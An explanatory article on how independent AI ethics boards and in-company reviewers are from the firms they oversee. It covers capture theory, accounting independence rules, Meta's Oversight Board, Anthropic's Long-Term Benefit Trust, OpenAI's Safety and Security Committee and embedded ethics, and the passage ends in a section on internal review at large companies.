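# Independence of AI Ethics Boards and of Reviewers Who Work Inside AI Companies

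## What an AI ethics board is and what makes one independent

An AI ethics board is a standing group meant to promote ethical conduct at a company that builds or sells artificial intelligence (AI). Some boards advise the company's leaders, some review its products and research, and a few decide individual cases. Not all boards last. Google closed an external AI council in 2019 about a week after announcing it, and nine of the eleven members of the ethics board at Axon, which makes Tasers, resigned in 2022. More recently, AI companies have also given reviewers from other organisations access to their offices and systems. In both arrangements, the company often chooses the reviewers, pays them and controls what they see. Accountants, bank supervisors and economists faced the question of whether to trust such findings long before AI companies did.

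### Where a board fits in a company

Shareholders own a company, and a board of directors governs it. The directors set priorities, oversee risks and can replace the chief executive, who runs the business with other senior managers. The law requires directors to act in the company's best interest, which lawyers call a fiduciary duty.

An ethics board is separate from this structure. Its most natural task is to advise the directors and monitor how they handle ethical questions, since many directors serve several companies part-time and need expert help to judge, for example, whether a new model could help someone make a weapon. Unlike a board of directors, which has powers by law, an ethics board has only the powers that a contract, a class of shares or the company's goodwill gives it.

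An internal board consists of employees. Google DeepMind's Responsibility and Safety Council, for example, recommends whether work on a model should go ahead and on what conditions. Employees know the organisation and can learn informally about things that never reach a formal report, but senior managers can dismiss any of them or dissolve the whole group. The members of an external board work elsewhere, and the board is sometimes a separate legal entity.

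A board's power is a separate question from where its members work. An advisory board makes recommendations that the company can ignore. In October 2025, OpenAI set up an external advisory council on AI and well-being, with experts in psychology, psychiatry and human-computer interaction, and acknowledged its limits: "We remain responsible for the decisions we make". A binding board makes decisions that the company has agreed to carry out. Meta's Oversight Board, the best-known example, rules on whether particular posts stay on Facebook and Instagram. It reviews content rather than AI models, but it has joined the debate about AI. In *Tying Tech to the Mast* (2026), board member Suzanne Nossel drew on her experience there to assess what effective oversight of AI would require. The Oversight Board's *Yes, AI Requires Independent Oversight, But We Have To Design It Right* (2026) is an open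 letter to the people building the technology.

Some binding commitments are stronger than others. If a company agrees by contract to follow its ethics board's decisions and then breaks the contract, it will typically have to pay compensation, but the ethics board cannot force it to comply. Rights under company law are stronger. For example, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, created a special class of shares for its Long-Term Benefit Trust. The shares give the Trust the right to elect some of the company's directors and, by design, eventually a majority.

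Serving on an ethics board is usually a part-time job; Axon's board, for example, held two official meetings a year. Internal and embedded reviewers spend far more time close to the company's work. An internal reviewer, such as an internal auditor, is an employee whose job is to review that work. An embedded reviewer is employed elsewhere but works for a time on the company's premises or systems to review its work. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, a proposal for outside audits of the leading AI developers, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) accept that internal auditors have some distance from product teams but consider them too dependent to give credible assurance on their own.

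### Seven questions about independence

A reviewer is independent if they can choose questions, reach conclusions and report them without the company under review being able to reward, punish or censor the reviewer. Most arrangements provide only some of this, so it helps to consider each part separately.

1. Who appoints the reviewers? A company that picks every member can pick people who already agree with it. Meta left the choice of the Oversight Board's first members to a special committee, and a committee of the board now selects new ones.
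2. Who can remove them? The safest rule allows removal for misconduct and never for an unwelcome conclusion. Renewable terms matter too, because a member who hopes for a second term has something to lose.
3. Who pays them? Axon paid its members $5,000 a year and another $5,000 for each meeting they attended. Meta instead funds a trust several years in advance, which makes the money harder to use as leverage. In other industries, as Brundage and colleagues note, an audit firm's independence typically comes into doubt once one client supplies 10% or 15% of its annual fees.
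4. Who decides what they see? A company can withhold evidence, but it can also deliver it late or bury it in long documents.
5. Who sets their questions? Brundage and colleagues warn that a narrow remit lets a company keep its commitments in form and break them in substance. They want auditors to choose their own methods and to widen an inquiry when something turns up.
6. Who approves what they publish? The company may have no say, a right to correct errors, or a veto.
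7. What must the company do in response? It may owe the reviewers nothing, a public answer, or obedience.

Whether reviewers can publish their findings usually depends on a contract. A non-disclosure agreement (NDA) is a contract that forbids a person to reveal specified information. Companies have ordinary reasons to want one, since reviewers may see trade secrets, users' data or security weaknesses. How far an NDA limits publication depends largely on the powers that come with it. A redaction right lets the company remove confidential information from a report before publication, while an approval right lets it decide whether the report is published at all. If loose wording lets the company alone decide what counts as confidential, it can remove a finding for being embarrassing, which can make a redaction right nearly as strong as an approval right.

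SecureBio, an outside organisation that tests AI models for biological risks, has published rules that guard against this. Developers see its reports in advance and may point out confidential business information, but they may not redact results to hide a model's performance. SecureBio also promises to tell readers whether any redactions materially affect its conclusions. Readers of other assessments often have less information, because Brundage and colleagues say that developers and assessors generally negotiate each contract separately and keep it strictly confidential.

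An invented example shows how the answers can diverge. Larkfield AI has an external ethics board of five people, on the following terms.

| Question | Arrangement at Larkfield | Independent of the company? |
|---|---|---|
| Who appoints? | A panel from three universities | Yes |
| Who can remove? | The other members, for misconduct only; one six-year term | Yes |
| Who pays? | Larkfield, from a budget it renews each January | No |
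| Who decides what they see? | Larkfield's legal department | No |
| Who sets the questions? | The board | Yes |
| Who approves publication? | The board; Larkfield may redact trade secrets, and a retired judge settles disputes | Yes |
| What must the company do? | Reply in public within 60 days; it may reject the advice | In part |

Larkfield could truthfully say that it neither picks its board's members nor censors their reports. But suppose the board asks whether the company rushed its latest release, and the legal department hands over the final test report but not the emails in which engineers begged for another month. The board chose its question and will publish its answer, but that answer will rest on evidence Larkfield selected. Counting how many tests of independence a board passes would therefore be misleading, because failing on access can undermine the rest. An internal reviewer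 at the same company might have roughly the opposite problem, with free access to the email archive but no protection against company control over their appointment, dismissal, pay or publication.

### Capture by money and capture by culture

Capture is the process by which a reviewer comes to serve the interests of the party under review. The theory grew out of the study of government regulators, and its best-known version is about material reward. In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler treated regulation as something industries acquire. The state can help an industry by granting subsidies, keeping out new competitors, holding back substitute products and fixing prices. Political parties need votes and resources, and an industry with a lot at stake will supply both, while an ordinary voter loses too little from any one favour to study or fight it.

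Part of Stigler's evidence came from the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s. States where railways carried freight over longer distances tended to allow heavier trucks. This fits his theory, because trucks competed with railways mainly on short routes. But Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, suggest that long hauls may just be more common in thinly populated states, where heavy trucks endanger fewer people. They also note that Stigler never used the phrase "regulatory capture", and that his claim that industry acquires regulation "as a rule" is hard to reconcile with the sweeping deregulation of airlines and trucking within a decade or so.

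These objections weaken Stigler's statistics more than his practical advice. Economists had long complained that the Interstate Commerce Commission favoured the railways it regulated. Stigler thought it useless to preach to the commissioners, and proposed instead to change the commission's political support and to "reward commissioners on a basis unrelated to their services to the carriers". For an ethics board, that means looking at whether members' fees, reappointment and prospects of later work depend on serving the company. The risk that reviewers will favour the company is, if anything, more direct than in Stigler's cases, because the company hires them itself, whereas an industry that wants a friendly regulator has to work through politicians.

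Regulators can favor the companies they oversee for reasons other than money. In *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis*, the legal scholar James Kwak (2014) asked why American bank regulators so often sided with the banks in the years before the crash of 2007–08. Self-interest was one possible reason. Kwak added another, which he named cultural capture. It works through identity, relationships and status. Regulators more readily adopt the views of people they see as members of their own group, people they meet socially, and people who are wealthy or eminent, even when that wealth or eminence has no bearing on the matter. An honest regulator may be influenced in these ways without noticing.

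Kwak's most telling example is about regulators who work on site, as the main supervisors of large American banks typically do. In 2010, staff who were setting up a new consumer protection bureau visited a major financial institution. An executive from another office introduced himself to someone he took for one of the visitors. "No, I'm one of you," replied the person, who in fact worked for the bank's usual regulator. One anecdote proves little about bank supervision in general, but a reviewer embedded at an AI company would be in much the same position.

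The book in which Kwak's chapter appeared defines capture more strictly, requiring that the industry itself deliberately turn regulation away from the public interest. Cultural capture may not meet that definition, because a reviewer can absorb a company's outlook without anyone planning it. But the company's intentions hardly matter to a reader who wants to know whether a report is reliable. A bigger problem, which Kwak concedes, is that in most cases nobody will be able to prove that culture decided an outcome, since a regulator who agrees with a bank may simply have found its arguments good. Likewise, a reviewer may clear an AI model because they have lost the will to object or because the model is safe. Controlled experiments on pay and familiarity can separate such causes, which case histories cannot do.

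Kwak also mentions a third route, which the legal scholar Wendy Wagner named "information capture". Interest groups send an agency so much complex material that the agency can no longer review it sceptically. A company could do the same to reviewers who depend on it to explain its systems.

### Independence in fact and in appearance

Since nobody can inspect a reviewer's motives directly, the accounting profession has rules about appearances as well. IESBA, the international board that writes the profession's code of ethics, distinguishes independence of mind from independence in appearance. Independence of mind, or independence in fact, means being able to reach a conclusion without influences that compromise professional judgement. Independence in appearance means avoiding ties and situations that would probably lead a sensible outsider who knows the relevant facts to doubt the reviewer's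 integrity, objectivity or scepticism. This imagined outsider need not be an accountant.

A reviewer can have either without the other. Someone who owns shares in an AI company may write a careful, harsh report about it and still fail the test of appearance. Someone with no financial tie may be biased after six months of lunches with the engineers, yet look independent to anyone who checks only for financial ties. Good answers to the seven questions are evidence of independence in appearance, because they concern arrangements that an outsider can in principle verify. Those arrangements make bias less likely but don't rule it out. A company with good answers could also still be ethics washing, which means using ethics bodies or principles to look responsible without changing its conduct.

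IESBA sorts threats to independence into five categories, and all five have counterparts in AI review. Self-interest covers the material rewards Stigler describes, and familiarity covers much of what Kwak describes. A self-review threat arises when a board helps write a safety policy and later has to judge whether it worked. A member who defends the company in the press creates an advocacy threat. Intimidation includes the fear of losing a contract or a building pass.

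The field is small, and many of the people who understand the most advanced AI systems hold shares in the companies that build them. Brundage and colleagues worry that excluding them all would leave too few qualified auditors. They would instead bar the lead auditor from holding shares directly in the company under audit and require everyone else on the team to disclose theirs.

### Access and dependence

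Reviewers who get access to a company's systems or documents tend to become dependent on the company. A critic who has no agreement with the company can publish anything, but knows little more than the public. To read internal documents or test an unreleased model, a reviewer ordinarily needs the company's permission, will probably have to sign an NDA, and may hope to be invited back. Brundage and colleagues say that payment should never depend on results, but acknowledge that this is not enough, because an auditor may still believe that future work or continued access depends on favourable findings. Yet they also want auditors to have much deeper access than is now usual, though auditors could see some of the most sensitive material only on site and under a restrictive NDA.

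Reviewers also cannot easily secure their independence by refusing the industry's money. A funding plan in Tech Policy Press describes philanthropic support for independent assessments as unpredictable and insufficient, and proposes that the leading AI companies pay into a common fund instead. This would make assessors less dependent on any single company, but not on the industry as a whole.

People who have considered this dilemma tend to take one of three positions. Some hold that review deserves trust only if the company does not appoint, pay or dismiss the reviewers. Others would put reviewers inside the company, because they think outsiders cannot learn enough to ask the right questions. A third group holds that only a public authority can have both access and independence, because it can demand evidence by law and does not need the company's permission to return.

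## The case for boards the company does not appoint, pay or dismiss

Structural separation means arranging a board's legal form, money and membership so that the company cannot cut its budget, fill its seats with friendlier people or close it. The case for it rests on what happens when the company and the board disagree about something expensive. A company can follow its board's advice for years while doing so costs little, but this doesn't show what it would do if the board asked it to delay a product worth billions. If the chief executive has these powers over the board, the members know it and may soften their advice long before anyone threatens them.

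Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* starts with the power that stockholders have over directors in an ordinary company. Stockholders elect directors, can remove them, can hold them to their fiduciary duties and often pay them in shares. All of this encourages directors to favour the stockholders' financial interests, and the people whom an AI model might harm have no comparable power over them. Stigler's proposal for railway commissioners followed similar reasoning.

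Company leaders who expect competitors or investors to tempt them later might agree to such a board while they still want to be bound by it. Nossel's essay *Tying Tech to the Mast* takes its title from the *Odyssey*, in which Odysseus has his crew tie him to the mast so that he can hear the Sirens without steering towards them.

Directors may also breach their legal duties by acting on good intentions. In *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (Ortutay, 2026), the law professor Stavros Gadinis gives the example of Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter in 2022. He argues that the offer was so high that the directors would have breached their duties by refusing it, even if they had thought Musk the wrong owner for a public forum. Anthropic and OpenAI are public benefit corporations, whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' returns. This legal form allows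 directors to put safety ahead of profit but doesn't require it, and advocates of separation want someone outside the company to have a say in choosing the directors.

### The tools of separation

The first tool is a separate legal entity. A company can abolish its own committee with a memo, whereas a separate entity has its own bank account, hires its own staff and can sue. Meta and Anthropic both used a purpose trust, which is set up to pursue a stated aim instead of benefiting named people. Unlike an ordinary trust, it has no beneficiaries who can take the trustees to court for misusing its property, so its founding document needs to specify who can enforce the trust.

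Money committed years ahead protects a board's independence less as it runs down, because members who want the board to survive must eventually ask for more. A permanent endowment would solve this but cost much more. A board that spends $35 million a year would need an endowment of about $875 million if it drew 4% annually.

If board members choose their own successors, the company cannot gradually change the board's outlook by filling vacancies. But the members may keep choosing people like themselves, and nobody outside the board can correct this. The choice of the first members therefore matters a great deal.

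A rule that board members can be removed only for cause, such as misconduct, protects them only if someone other than the company decides what counts as misconduct. Renewable terms weaken this protection.

The last tool is to put the board's powers in company law, because courts typically award only compensation for a broken contract. In the United States and England, they order a party to do what it promised, a remedy called specific performance, only when money would be inadequate. Suppose Larkfield AI, the invented company from earlier, promises by contract not to release any model its ethics board rejects, and then releases one. The board's members would have lost no money, and the people at risk never signed the contract, so a court might award only a token sum. The contract could say that both sides accept specific performance, but a judge would still have to agree, and the model might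 be on sale for months before the hearing.

Suppose the board holds a special share that elects most of Larkfield's directors. This right is part of the company's constitution, and the board does not have to prove a loss to enforce it. If Larkfield refuses to seat the new directors, the board can ask a court to declare who the directors are. Delaware, the legal home of many large American companies, has a court procedure for this kind of dispute. Once in office, the new directors can replace the chief executive.

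But the share only lets the board elect directors. The board cannot use it to recall a model, and the directors owe their duties to the company and may disagree with the board. A contract can directly govern a particular decision, such as a release or a post, while a share right affects it only indirectly. However, the remedy for breach of contract is weak, and a share right has a strong one.

### Meta's Oversight Board

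Meta, then called Facebook, set up a purpose trust in Delaware in 2019 for its Oversight Board. The trust funds a limited liability company that contracts with the board's members and employs their staff, so nobody on the board works for Meta. Meta still has some control because it appoints the trustees, who manage the company and formally appoint board members.

Members serve three-year terms, renewable twice. The trustees may remove a member for breaking the code of conduct, but not for the content of a decision. Since the board's own committee selects candidates, the board's independence is probably weakest on funding. Meta put $130 million into the trust in 2019, which it expected to last about six years, and added $150 million in 2022. The board still cut some of its staff in 2024. Meta later committed to funding the board through 2027, with at least $35 million a year.

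The board can review only a tiny share of the disputes that reach it. In 2021, its first full year, users submitted more than a million appeals. The board decided 20 cases and overturned Meta's decision in 14. It later added a shorter procedure for simple cases, which raised its output to more than 50 decisions in 2023. The reversals suggest that members are willing to rule against the company that funds them, but they are a poor measure of how often Meta gets moderation wrong, because the board picks difficult and important cases.

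Meta must carry out the Oversight Board's ruling on a particular post unless doing so would break the law. The board's other recommendations are advisory, but Meta must respond to them publicly within 60 days. In a 2023 case from Cambodia, the board ordered Meta to remove a video in which the prime minister, Hun Sen, threatened his opponents with violence. Meta had left the video up because it considered it newsworthy. The board also recommended suspending his accounts for six months. Meta removed the video but declined to suspend the accounts.

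Meta has consistently obeyed the board's binding rulings. By the end of 2025 the board had also made more than 300 recommendations and counted about 75% of them as implemented or in progress. That is a better record than most advisory bodies could show, but every recommendation counts equally, whether it is to translate a rule into another language or to suspend a head of government. Meta can therefore raise the percentage by accepting the easier ones.

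A more serious disagreement came in January 2025, when Meta announced that it would end its fact-checking programme in the United States, replace it with notes written by users, and relax its rules on hateful speech about subjects such as immigration and gender. The board had no power to stop these changes. In April 2025 it criticised Meta for making them hastily and for publishing nothing about any prior study of their effects on human rights, and it recommended that Meta assess those effects. Meta made the changes without altering the board's charter, members or funding, since it had always controlled the rules that the board applies.

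The board was still deciding cases in 2026, and in January it took up its first on the permanent ban of an account. By late 2026, about a year of Meta's funding commitment remained. Meta would be deciding whether to renew it after the board had publicly criticised the company's most important policy change in years, which is roughly the situation in which advance funding is meant to protect a board.

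### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust holds special shares, called Class T, that let it elect and remove directors and do little else. It does not rule on individual cases. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) describes a gradual increase in the number of board seats the Trust can fill, and since February 2026 it has had the right to elect four of the seven directors.

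The Trust has not always made full use of its right to choose a majority of the directors. Its directors include Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix, and Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, whom it appointed in April 2026. In *Anthropic's corporate structure*, loops (2026), a pseudonymous writer on the forum LessWrong, infers that the Trust also chose Chris Liddell, a former White House official. The Trust's fourth director, the software executive Jay Kreps, resigned in May, and by early October the Trust had not replaced him, although it could have. For at least four months, that left three directors on each side, and the chief executive could break a tie under the charter then in force.

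Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public in October 2026 and sold them in November. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which American law requires before such a sale, confirmed that directors elected through Class T would make up a majority of the board. The company also created a single Class F share for its seven co-founders. This share carries 50.1% of the vote on general matters, including the election of the other three directors, however many ordinary shares the company issues.

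The Trust's majority on the board is conditional. Ortutay reports that the Trust elects three directors by itself and the founders' majority decides who fills another three seats. The Trust also nominates the seventh director, but it needs the consent of the board's nominating committee, which the founders will probably control, to appoint or remove that person. Gadinis concludes that trustees who disagree with their directors "may not be able to remove a majority".

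The Trust's power over the board makes Anthropic a "controlled company" under the rules of Nasdaq, where its shares trade, and controlled companies do not need an independent nominating committee. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report, Anthropic is using this exemption to put its president and co-founder, Daniela Amodei, on the committee. The Trust was designed to be independent of management, but a side effect of its power is that a senior manager can help decide who fills the seat that could break a tie.

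Investors have much less influence over Anthropic than its founders do. Amazon owns 14.6% of the company and Google 13.4%, but Zinner (2026) explains in *Anthropic After the IPO* that their Class N shares carry no vote on general matters. This structure should reassure someone who worries mainly about shareholders demanding faster profits, but it offers less reassurance to someone who worries about the founders' judgement.

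The founders' share lapses if fewer than three of the seven founders remain in their joint company for 90 days, while the Trust's share has no expiry date (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). If the founders' share lapsed, the Trust would have more influence over board elections than any other party. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, expects the Trust to run the company at that point, but sees it as a body more for good governance than for AI safety.

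The trustees choose their own successors by majority vote after giving notice to the nominating committee. They serve one-year terms, renewable without limit. Four of the five seats were filled as of the share sale. The chair is Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative. The others are Richard Fontaine, the head of a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist who joined in October. Anthropic describes the trustees as financially disinterested, and their special share pays nothing.

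The fifth seat fell vacant in August, when Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of California's Supreme Court, left to become Anthropic's chief global affairs officer (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*). Nothing suggests that Cuéllar favoured the company as a trustee. But a company can still hire a trustee it has no power to dismiss, and the prospect of an executive's job could influence a trustee as much as a fee could. A waiting period between the two posts would reduce this risk.

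How easily others can change the Trust matters as much as its powers. In the pre-sale charter, loops found nothing that let other shareholders override the Trust. Converting Class T shares into ordinary shares required the consent of the Trust and of large majorities of several other share classes. The Trust's rules are in a separate agreement, which was still unpublished in early October. When Anthropic introduced the Trust in 2023, it said that sufficiently large majorities of stockholders could change the Trust without the trustees' consent, and that the required majority would rise as the Trust gained power. Anthropic called these provisions a failsafe for an experiment.

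The October filing added Class E shares, which give employees other than the founders a vote on limited matters. Mowshowitz reads the filing as allowing the founders to overrule the Trust if the employees side with them. This would protect the Trust against founders acting alone, but less well in a dispute where caution threatened the company's value, since many employees own shares too.

According to the filing, the Trust has no authority over daily management or strategy (Popular AI, *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*, 2026). Trustees advise on major decisions, and the company must notify them before certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else. The Trust can also block some important decisions, according to a Wall Street Journal article that Bilanz published in German as *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt*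 (2026).

### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

In November 2023, the board of OpenAI's nonprofit, which was legally separate from the business it controlled, used its strongest power and dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. Nearly all of the roughly 770 employees threatened to leave, many for Microsoft, the main investor, which had offered to hire them. Altman was back within five days, and three of the four directors who had voted against him left the board. Nobody disputed the board's legal right to dismiss him, but it lost because the staff and Microsoft could take most of the company's value elsewhere, which no charter can prevent.

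OpenAI created the Safety and Security Committee in May 2024, with Altman as a member. He left it that September, and Zico Kolter, a professor of computer science at Carnegie Mellon University, became chair. The committee could now delay a model's release until OpenAI had dealt with its concerns.

Its position became firmer in October 2025, when OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation under a renamed nonprofit parent, the OpenAI Foundation. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities in their states, had to be satisfied first. OpenAI made several commitments to them:

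- The committee belongs to the Foundation and not to the company.
- It can require safety measures, up to halting a release, even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release.
- On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only the mission and not shareholders' returns.
- The committee's chair sits on the Foundation's board but not the company's. The chair may attend all of the company's board meetings and receives the information its directors get.
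- The attorneys general receive advance notice of significant changes in governance.

On paper, the committee has the most direct power of the three bodies, since neither the Oversight Board nor Anthropic's Trust can halt a model's release. Its weakness is that, at the time of the restructuring, all four of its members except Kolter also sat on the company's board. A member might approve a product plan as a director of the company and then have to judge its safety for the Foundation, which is close to what accountants call a self-review threat. The Foundation's wealth also consists largely of its stake in OpenAI, so it too would lose from a delay that hurts the company.

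OpenAI promised to reduce the overlap slightly by having at least two Foundation directors, including Kolter, who do not sit on the company's board within a year, by October 2026. The promise does not require a second outsider on the committee.

Outsiders cannot easily tell how the committee uses its power. In a November 2025 interview, Kolter declined to say whether it had ever stopped a release, because its proceedings are confidential. If it never intervened, the public would not know whether it saw no need to or was afraid to. As of late 2026, its known powers depend on the 2025 commitments, which officials outside the company have some ability to enforce. The Oversight Board and Anthropic's Trust have no equivalent.

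### The seven questions applied

| Question | Meta's Oversight Board | Anthropic's Trust | OpenAI's committee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints? | Trustees, from candidates the board selects; Meta appoints the trustees | The sitting trustees | The Foundation's board |
| Who can remove? | The trustees, for misconduct only | One-year terms, which fellow trustees can renew | The Foundation's board |
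| Who pays? | A trust that Meta funds years ahead | Anthropic's arrangements are meant to limit trustees' exposure to its results | The Foundation, whose wealth is mostly OpenAI stock |
| Who decides what they see? | Largely Meta | Largely Anthropic, with a duty to give notice of certain actions | The chair gets what the company's directors get |
| Who sets the questions? | The board, among disputes about content | The trustees, when advising | The committee, on safety and security |
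| Who approves publication? | The board | The trustees have no duty to publish | The committee keeps its proceedings confidential |
| What must the company do? | Obey on individual posts; answer other advice | Accept the directors the Trust validly elects | Obey, including by halting a release |

The Oversight Board comes closest to the ideal of members who are separate from the company and publish their views, but its binding power is the narrowest. OpenAI's committee has a great deal of power but little independence from the people it checks. A company could combine the Oversight Board's membership rules with the committee's power over releases. No leading AI company has agreed to do so, presumably because such a body could block a product launch and then tell the press why.

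### Objections to structural separation

Critics point out that founders still write the charter, so the people a board is supposed to restrain decide its purpose, its limits and usually its first members. When members choose their successors, the effect of that first choice can last for decades. Advocates reply that somebody has to write the document and that, unless the law intervenes, only the company can give its powers away. They would instead judge a board by whether its founders can rewrite the rules alone. Both trusts do fairly well by that standard. Amending the Oversight Board's charter requires the agreement of Meta, the trustees and a majority of the board, and Anthropic's pre-sale charter protected Class T in a similar way.

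The reply is sound but incomplete, because a company can also change the voting structure around a board or the rules the board applies. Anthropic's founders gained 50.1% of the general vote without taking away the Trust's special share, and Meta rewrote its content rules without amending the board's charter. A stronger charter would require the board's consent to new classes of voting shares, or at least a period of public notice before the company changes the rules the board applies.

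A second objection is that a company can give a board complete independence over decisions that hardly matter to the company. Removing one post barely affects Meta's business, while a binding ruling on how its systems rank billions of posts might affect it a great deal, and the board has no power to make one. Defenders answer that narrow powers can grow. The Oversight Board at first heard only appeals against removals. In 2021 it began to hear complaints about posts that Meta had left up, and its 2026 case on account bans widened its scope again. Its published reasons also matter beyond the case at hand, because journalists and regulators can cite them. Both points are true, but each extension needed Meta's cooperation, so a company could refuse to let its board's powers grow. For an AI developer, the obvious test is whether the board's binding power includes the decision to release a model.

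The hardest objection to answer is that outsiders know less than the people they review. In 2021 the Oversight Board considered Facebook's suspension of Donald Trump and sent the company 46 questions, seven of which Facebook declined to answer in full. That autumn the press revealed the extent of Facebook's cross-check programme, which gave posts by prominent users extra review before removal. Facebook had told the board that the programme affected only a small number of decisions, though it covered millions of users. The board complained that the company had not been fully forthcoming. Facebook could not dismiss the board's members for asking questions, but they did not know enough to press the company about cross-check until someone leaked the documents.

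Advocates of separation reply that the remedy is a right to information, which a board can have while remaining independent. Shares that carry the right to elect directors help, because a director of a Delaware company is legally entitled to inspect its books and records for purposes related to the job. The directors whom Anthropic's Trust elects therefore have access that the Oversight Board lacks, and Kolter's seat at OpenAI's board meetings gives him similar access. Those directors cannot freely publish what they find, because they owe duties to the company. A right to inspect records is also most useful to someone who already suspects which records matter. Board papers rarely mention tests that engineers decided not to run, and a part-time director may never meet those engineers.

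## The case for reviewers who work inside the company

Reviewers who work inside a company can talk every day to engineers whom a part-time director may never meet. They attend design meetings, so they hear about a risky plan before anyone has carried it out. They find out who ran a test and who argued against running it, and they can ask those people questions directly instead of going through the legal department. They may also be able to read the code. An outside board might learn from a report that a chatbot has a filter for conversations about self-harm, but a reviewer who can read the code could see that the filter works only in English.

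Reviewers who work inside the company also have more time to act. Willem, Fritzsche and colleagues (2024) note in *Embedded Ethics in Practice* that people can fix a technology's ethical problems only once they have noticed them, and by then it may already have done harm. A company can change its plan for training data in an afternoon, but the same change could take months once it has trained a model on that data and promised hospitals a release date. Outside reviewers often arrive at this later stage, when the company has most reason to resist them.

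Engineers are also more likely to listen to someone who understands their work. *Epistemic Trust as a Mechanism for Ethics Integration* (Lange, Keeling and colleagues, 2026) describes a workshop at Google in which the lead facilitator got the design of the team's system wrong, and several engineers visibly withdrew. They rejoined the discussion after a second facilitator, who knew the technology better, admitted the mistake and showed that the ethical point still held.

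### Embedded ethics

Embedded ethics is a method in which ethicists work alongside developers for the whole of a project. McLennan, Fiske and colleagues (2022), in *Embedded ethics*, proposed it for medical AI but consider it widely applicable. The ethicist can be an employee or can come from another organisation, such as a university. In outline, the method works like this:

1. Before development starts, the team agrees how often the ethicist and developers will meet, who takes the final decisions and how they will handle disagreements.
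2. The ethicist learns the basics of the technology and of the field that will use it. For a medical product, that means some machine learning and some clinical practice.
3. The ethicist attends regular meetings. Calling one in only when the developers notice a problem is not enough, because they may not recognise an ethical problem when they see one.
4. The ethicist looks for points of uncertainty or disagreement, such as who will benefit from the product, whether the training data is biased and what the product might do to jobs.
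5. For each issue, the ethicist states which ethical theory the analysis relies on and why it suits the project, and compares the issue with similar cases in the literature.
6. The ethicist and developers work out defensible options together, and return to the issues as the project moves from planning to programming, testing and use.
7. The team reports the issues, its reasoning and any remaining disagreements, as far as confidentiality allows.

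Ideally the ethicist is a dedicated member of the team. McLennan and colleagues give the example of Jeantine Lunshof, an ethicist who spent years at Harvard's Wyss Institute, where she attended lab meetings, co-wrote papers and helped draft research protocols. If a project cannot afford a dedicated ethicist, one who works elsewhere can join its meetings regularly.

The Technical University of Munich began piloting the method in 2019, and Willem and colleagues draw on seven projects there. One developed tools for diagnosing skin conditions, another built robots to assist older people, and a third wrote an algorithm to advise on moral dilemmas in hospitals. The ethicists used nine tools, including interviews with team members, observation of their daily work and checks for bias. Research consortia ran all seven projects, and their members had less reason than a company's product team to rush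 a launch.

McLennan and colleagues deliberately don't use embedded ethics as oversight, because they think open discussion depends on not trying to govern what developers do. In one version of their model, the lead developer remains responsible for every decision. An ethicist in this role may well improve a product, but would be a poor choice to certify it afterwards, because they would be judging their own advice.

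Closeness to a project can also narrow the questions an ethicist asks. *Ethical Design of Data-Driven Decision Support Tools for Improving Cancer Care*, a review by ethicists embedded in a European cancer project, favours an embedded role but warns that it may leave more fundamental questions unexamined, such as the growing influence of large technology companies on health care. An ethicist in a design meeting may discuss how an app should ask for consent without asking whether the hospital should buy it.

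### Evidence on results

Researchers know more about how to run such collaborations than about whether they make products safer. Much of the evidence comes from a related method, socio-technical integration research, in which a social scientist or humanities scholar regularly asks scientists structured questions about the decisions they are making. In *Midstream Modulation in Biotechnology Industry*, Flipse, van der Sanden and Osseweijer (2012) used a version of it in companies, where an "embedded humanist" met regularly with industrial researchers. According to Lange and colleagues, studies of this method in a variety of laboratories have recorded changes in what scientists consider and do.

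Some of the studies are very small. *Enhancing translation capacities of COVID-19 researchers through interdisciplinary collaboration* followed five early-career researchers through twelve weekly exercises, with an interview before and after. This design can show in detail how one person's thinking develops, but not how often the method works or whether the five would have changed anyway during a pandemic.

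The most extensive experience inside an AI company comes from Google, where Lange and colleagues ran more than 70 ethics workshops for about 1,000 participants between 2019 and 2025. In each one- or two-day workshop, engineers read a story about their product's future, played the parts of users, regulators or people who might misuse it, and discussed which values were at stake. They then wrote down commitments, such as a design change or further investigation.

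Teams kept paying attention to commitments written into their ordinary planning documents, while workshops that ended in general discussion typically had little lasting effect. Teams close to a major launch tended to postpone taking part, which is when a review might matter most. In one session, a senior manager presented the project's ethics as a justification for decisions already made, and the junior staff mostly stayed silent. The facilitators then collected written answers before anyone spoke, and by the afternoon junior engineers were challenging him.

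These findings have limits. Teams volunteered, so the workshops probably attracted people who already cared about ethics. The analysis relied on the facilitators' notes, interviews and discussions, without a formal evaluation of outcomes. Most of the researchers had worked at Google, and three held shares in its parent company, Alphabet, but they acknowledge the danger of capture. Facilitators win engineers' trust partly by showing that ethics serves the team's goals. If engineers come to value ethics only as "good for the product", facilitators may no longer be able to use it to challenge the product.

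The Center for Neurotechnology, an American research centre, kept a dedicated ethics team for ten years, according to *A Novel Pathway for Integrating Ethics into Digital Technology Design*. The centre's scientists told interviewers that they had come to expect ethics to be part of their research, but that the team's effect was hard to measure.

### Internal review at Microsoft, Google DeepMind and IBM

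Large companies have mostly relied on committees of their own staff. In 2017 Microsoft set up the Aether (AI, Ethics and Effects in Engineering and Research) committee, which drew members from research, engineering and policy teams across the company to advise its leaders. Eric Horvitz, a senior researcher who helped found the committee, said in 2018 that Microsoft had given up significant sales because of the committee's advice and had written limits on use into other contracts, though he did not name the customers.

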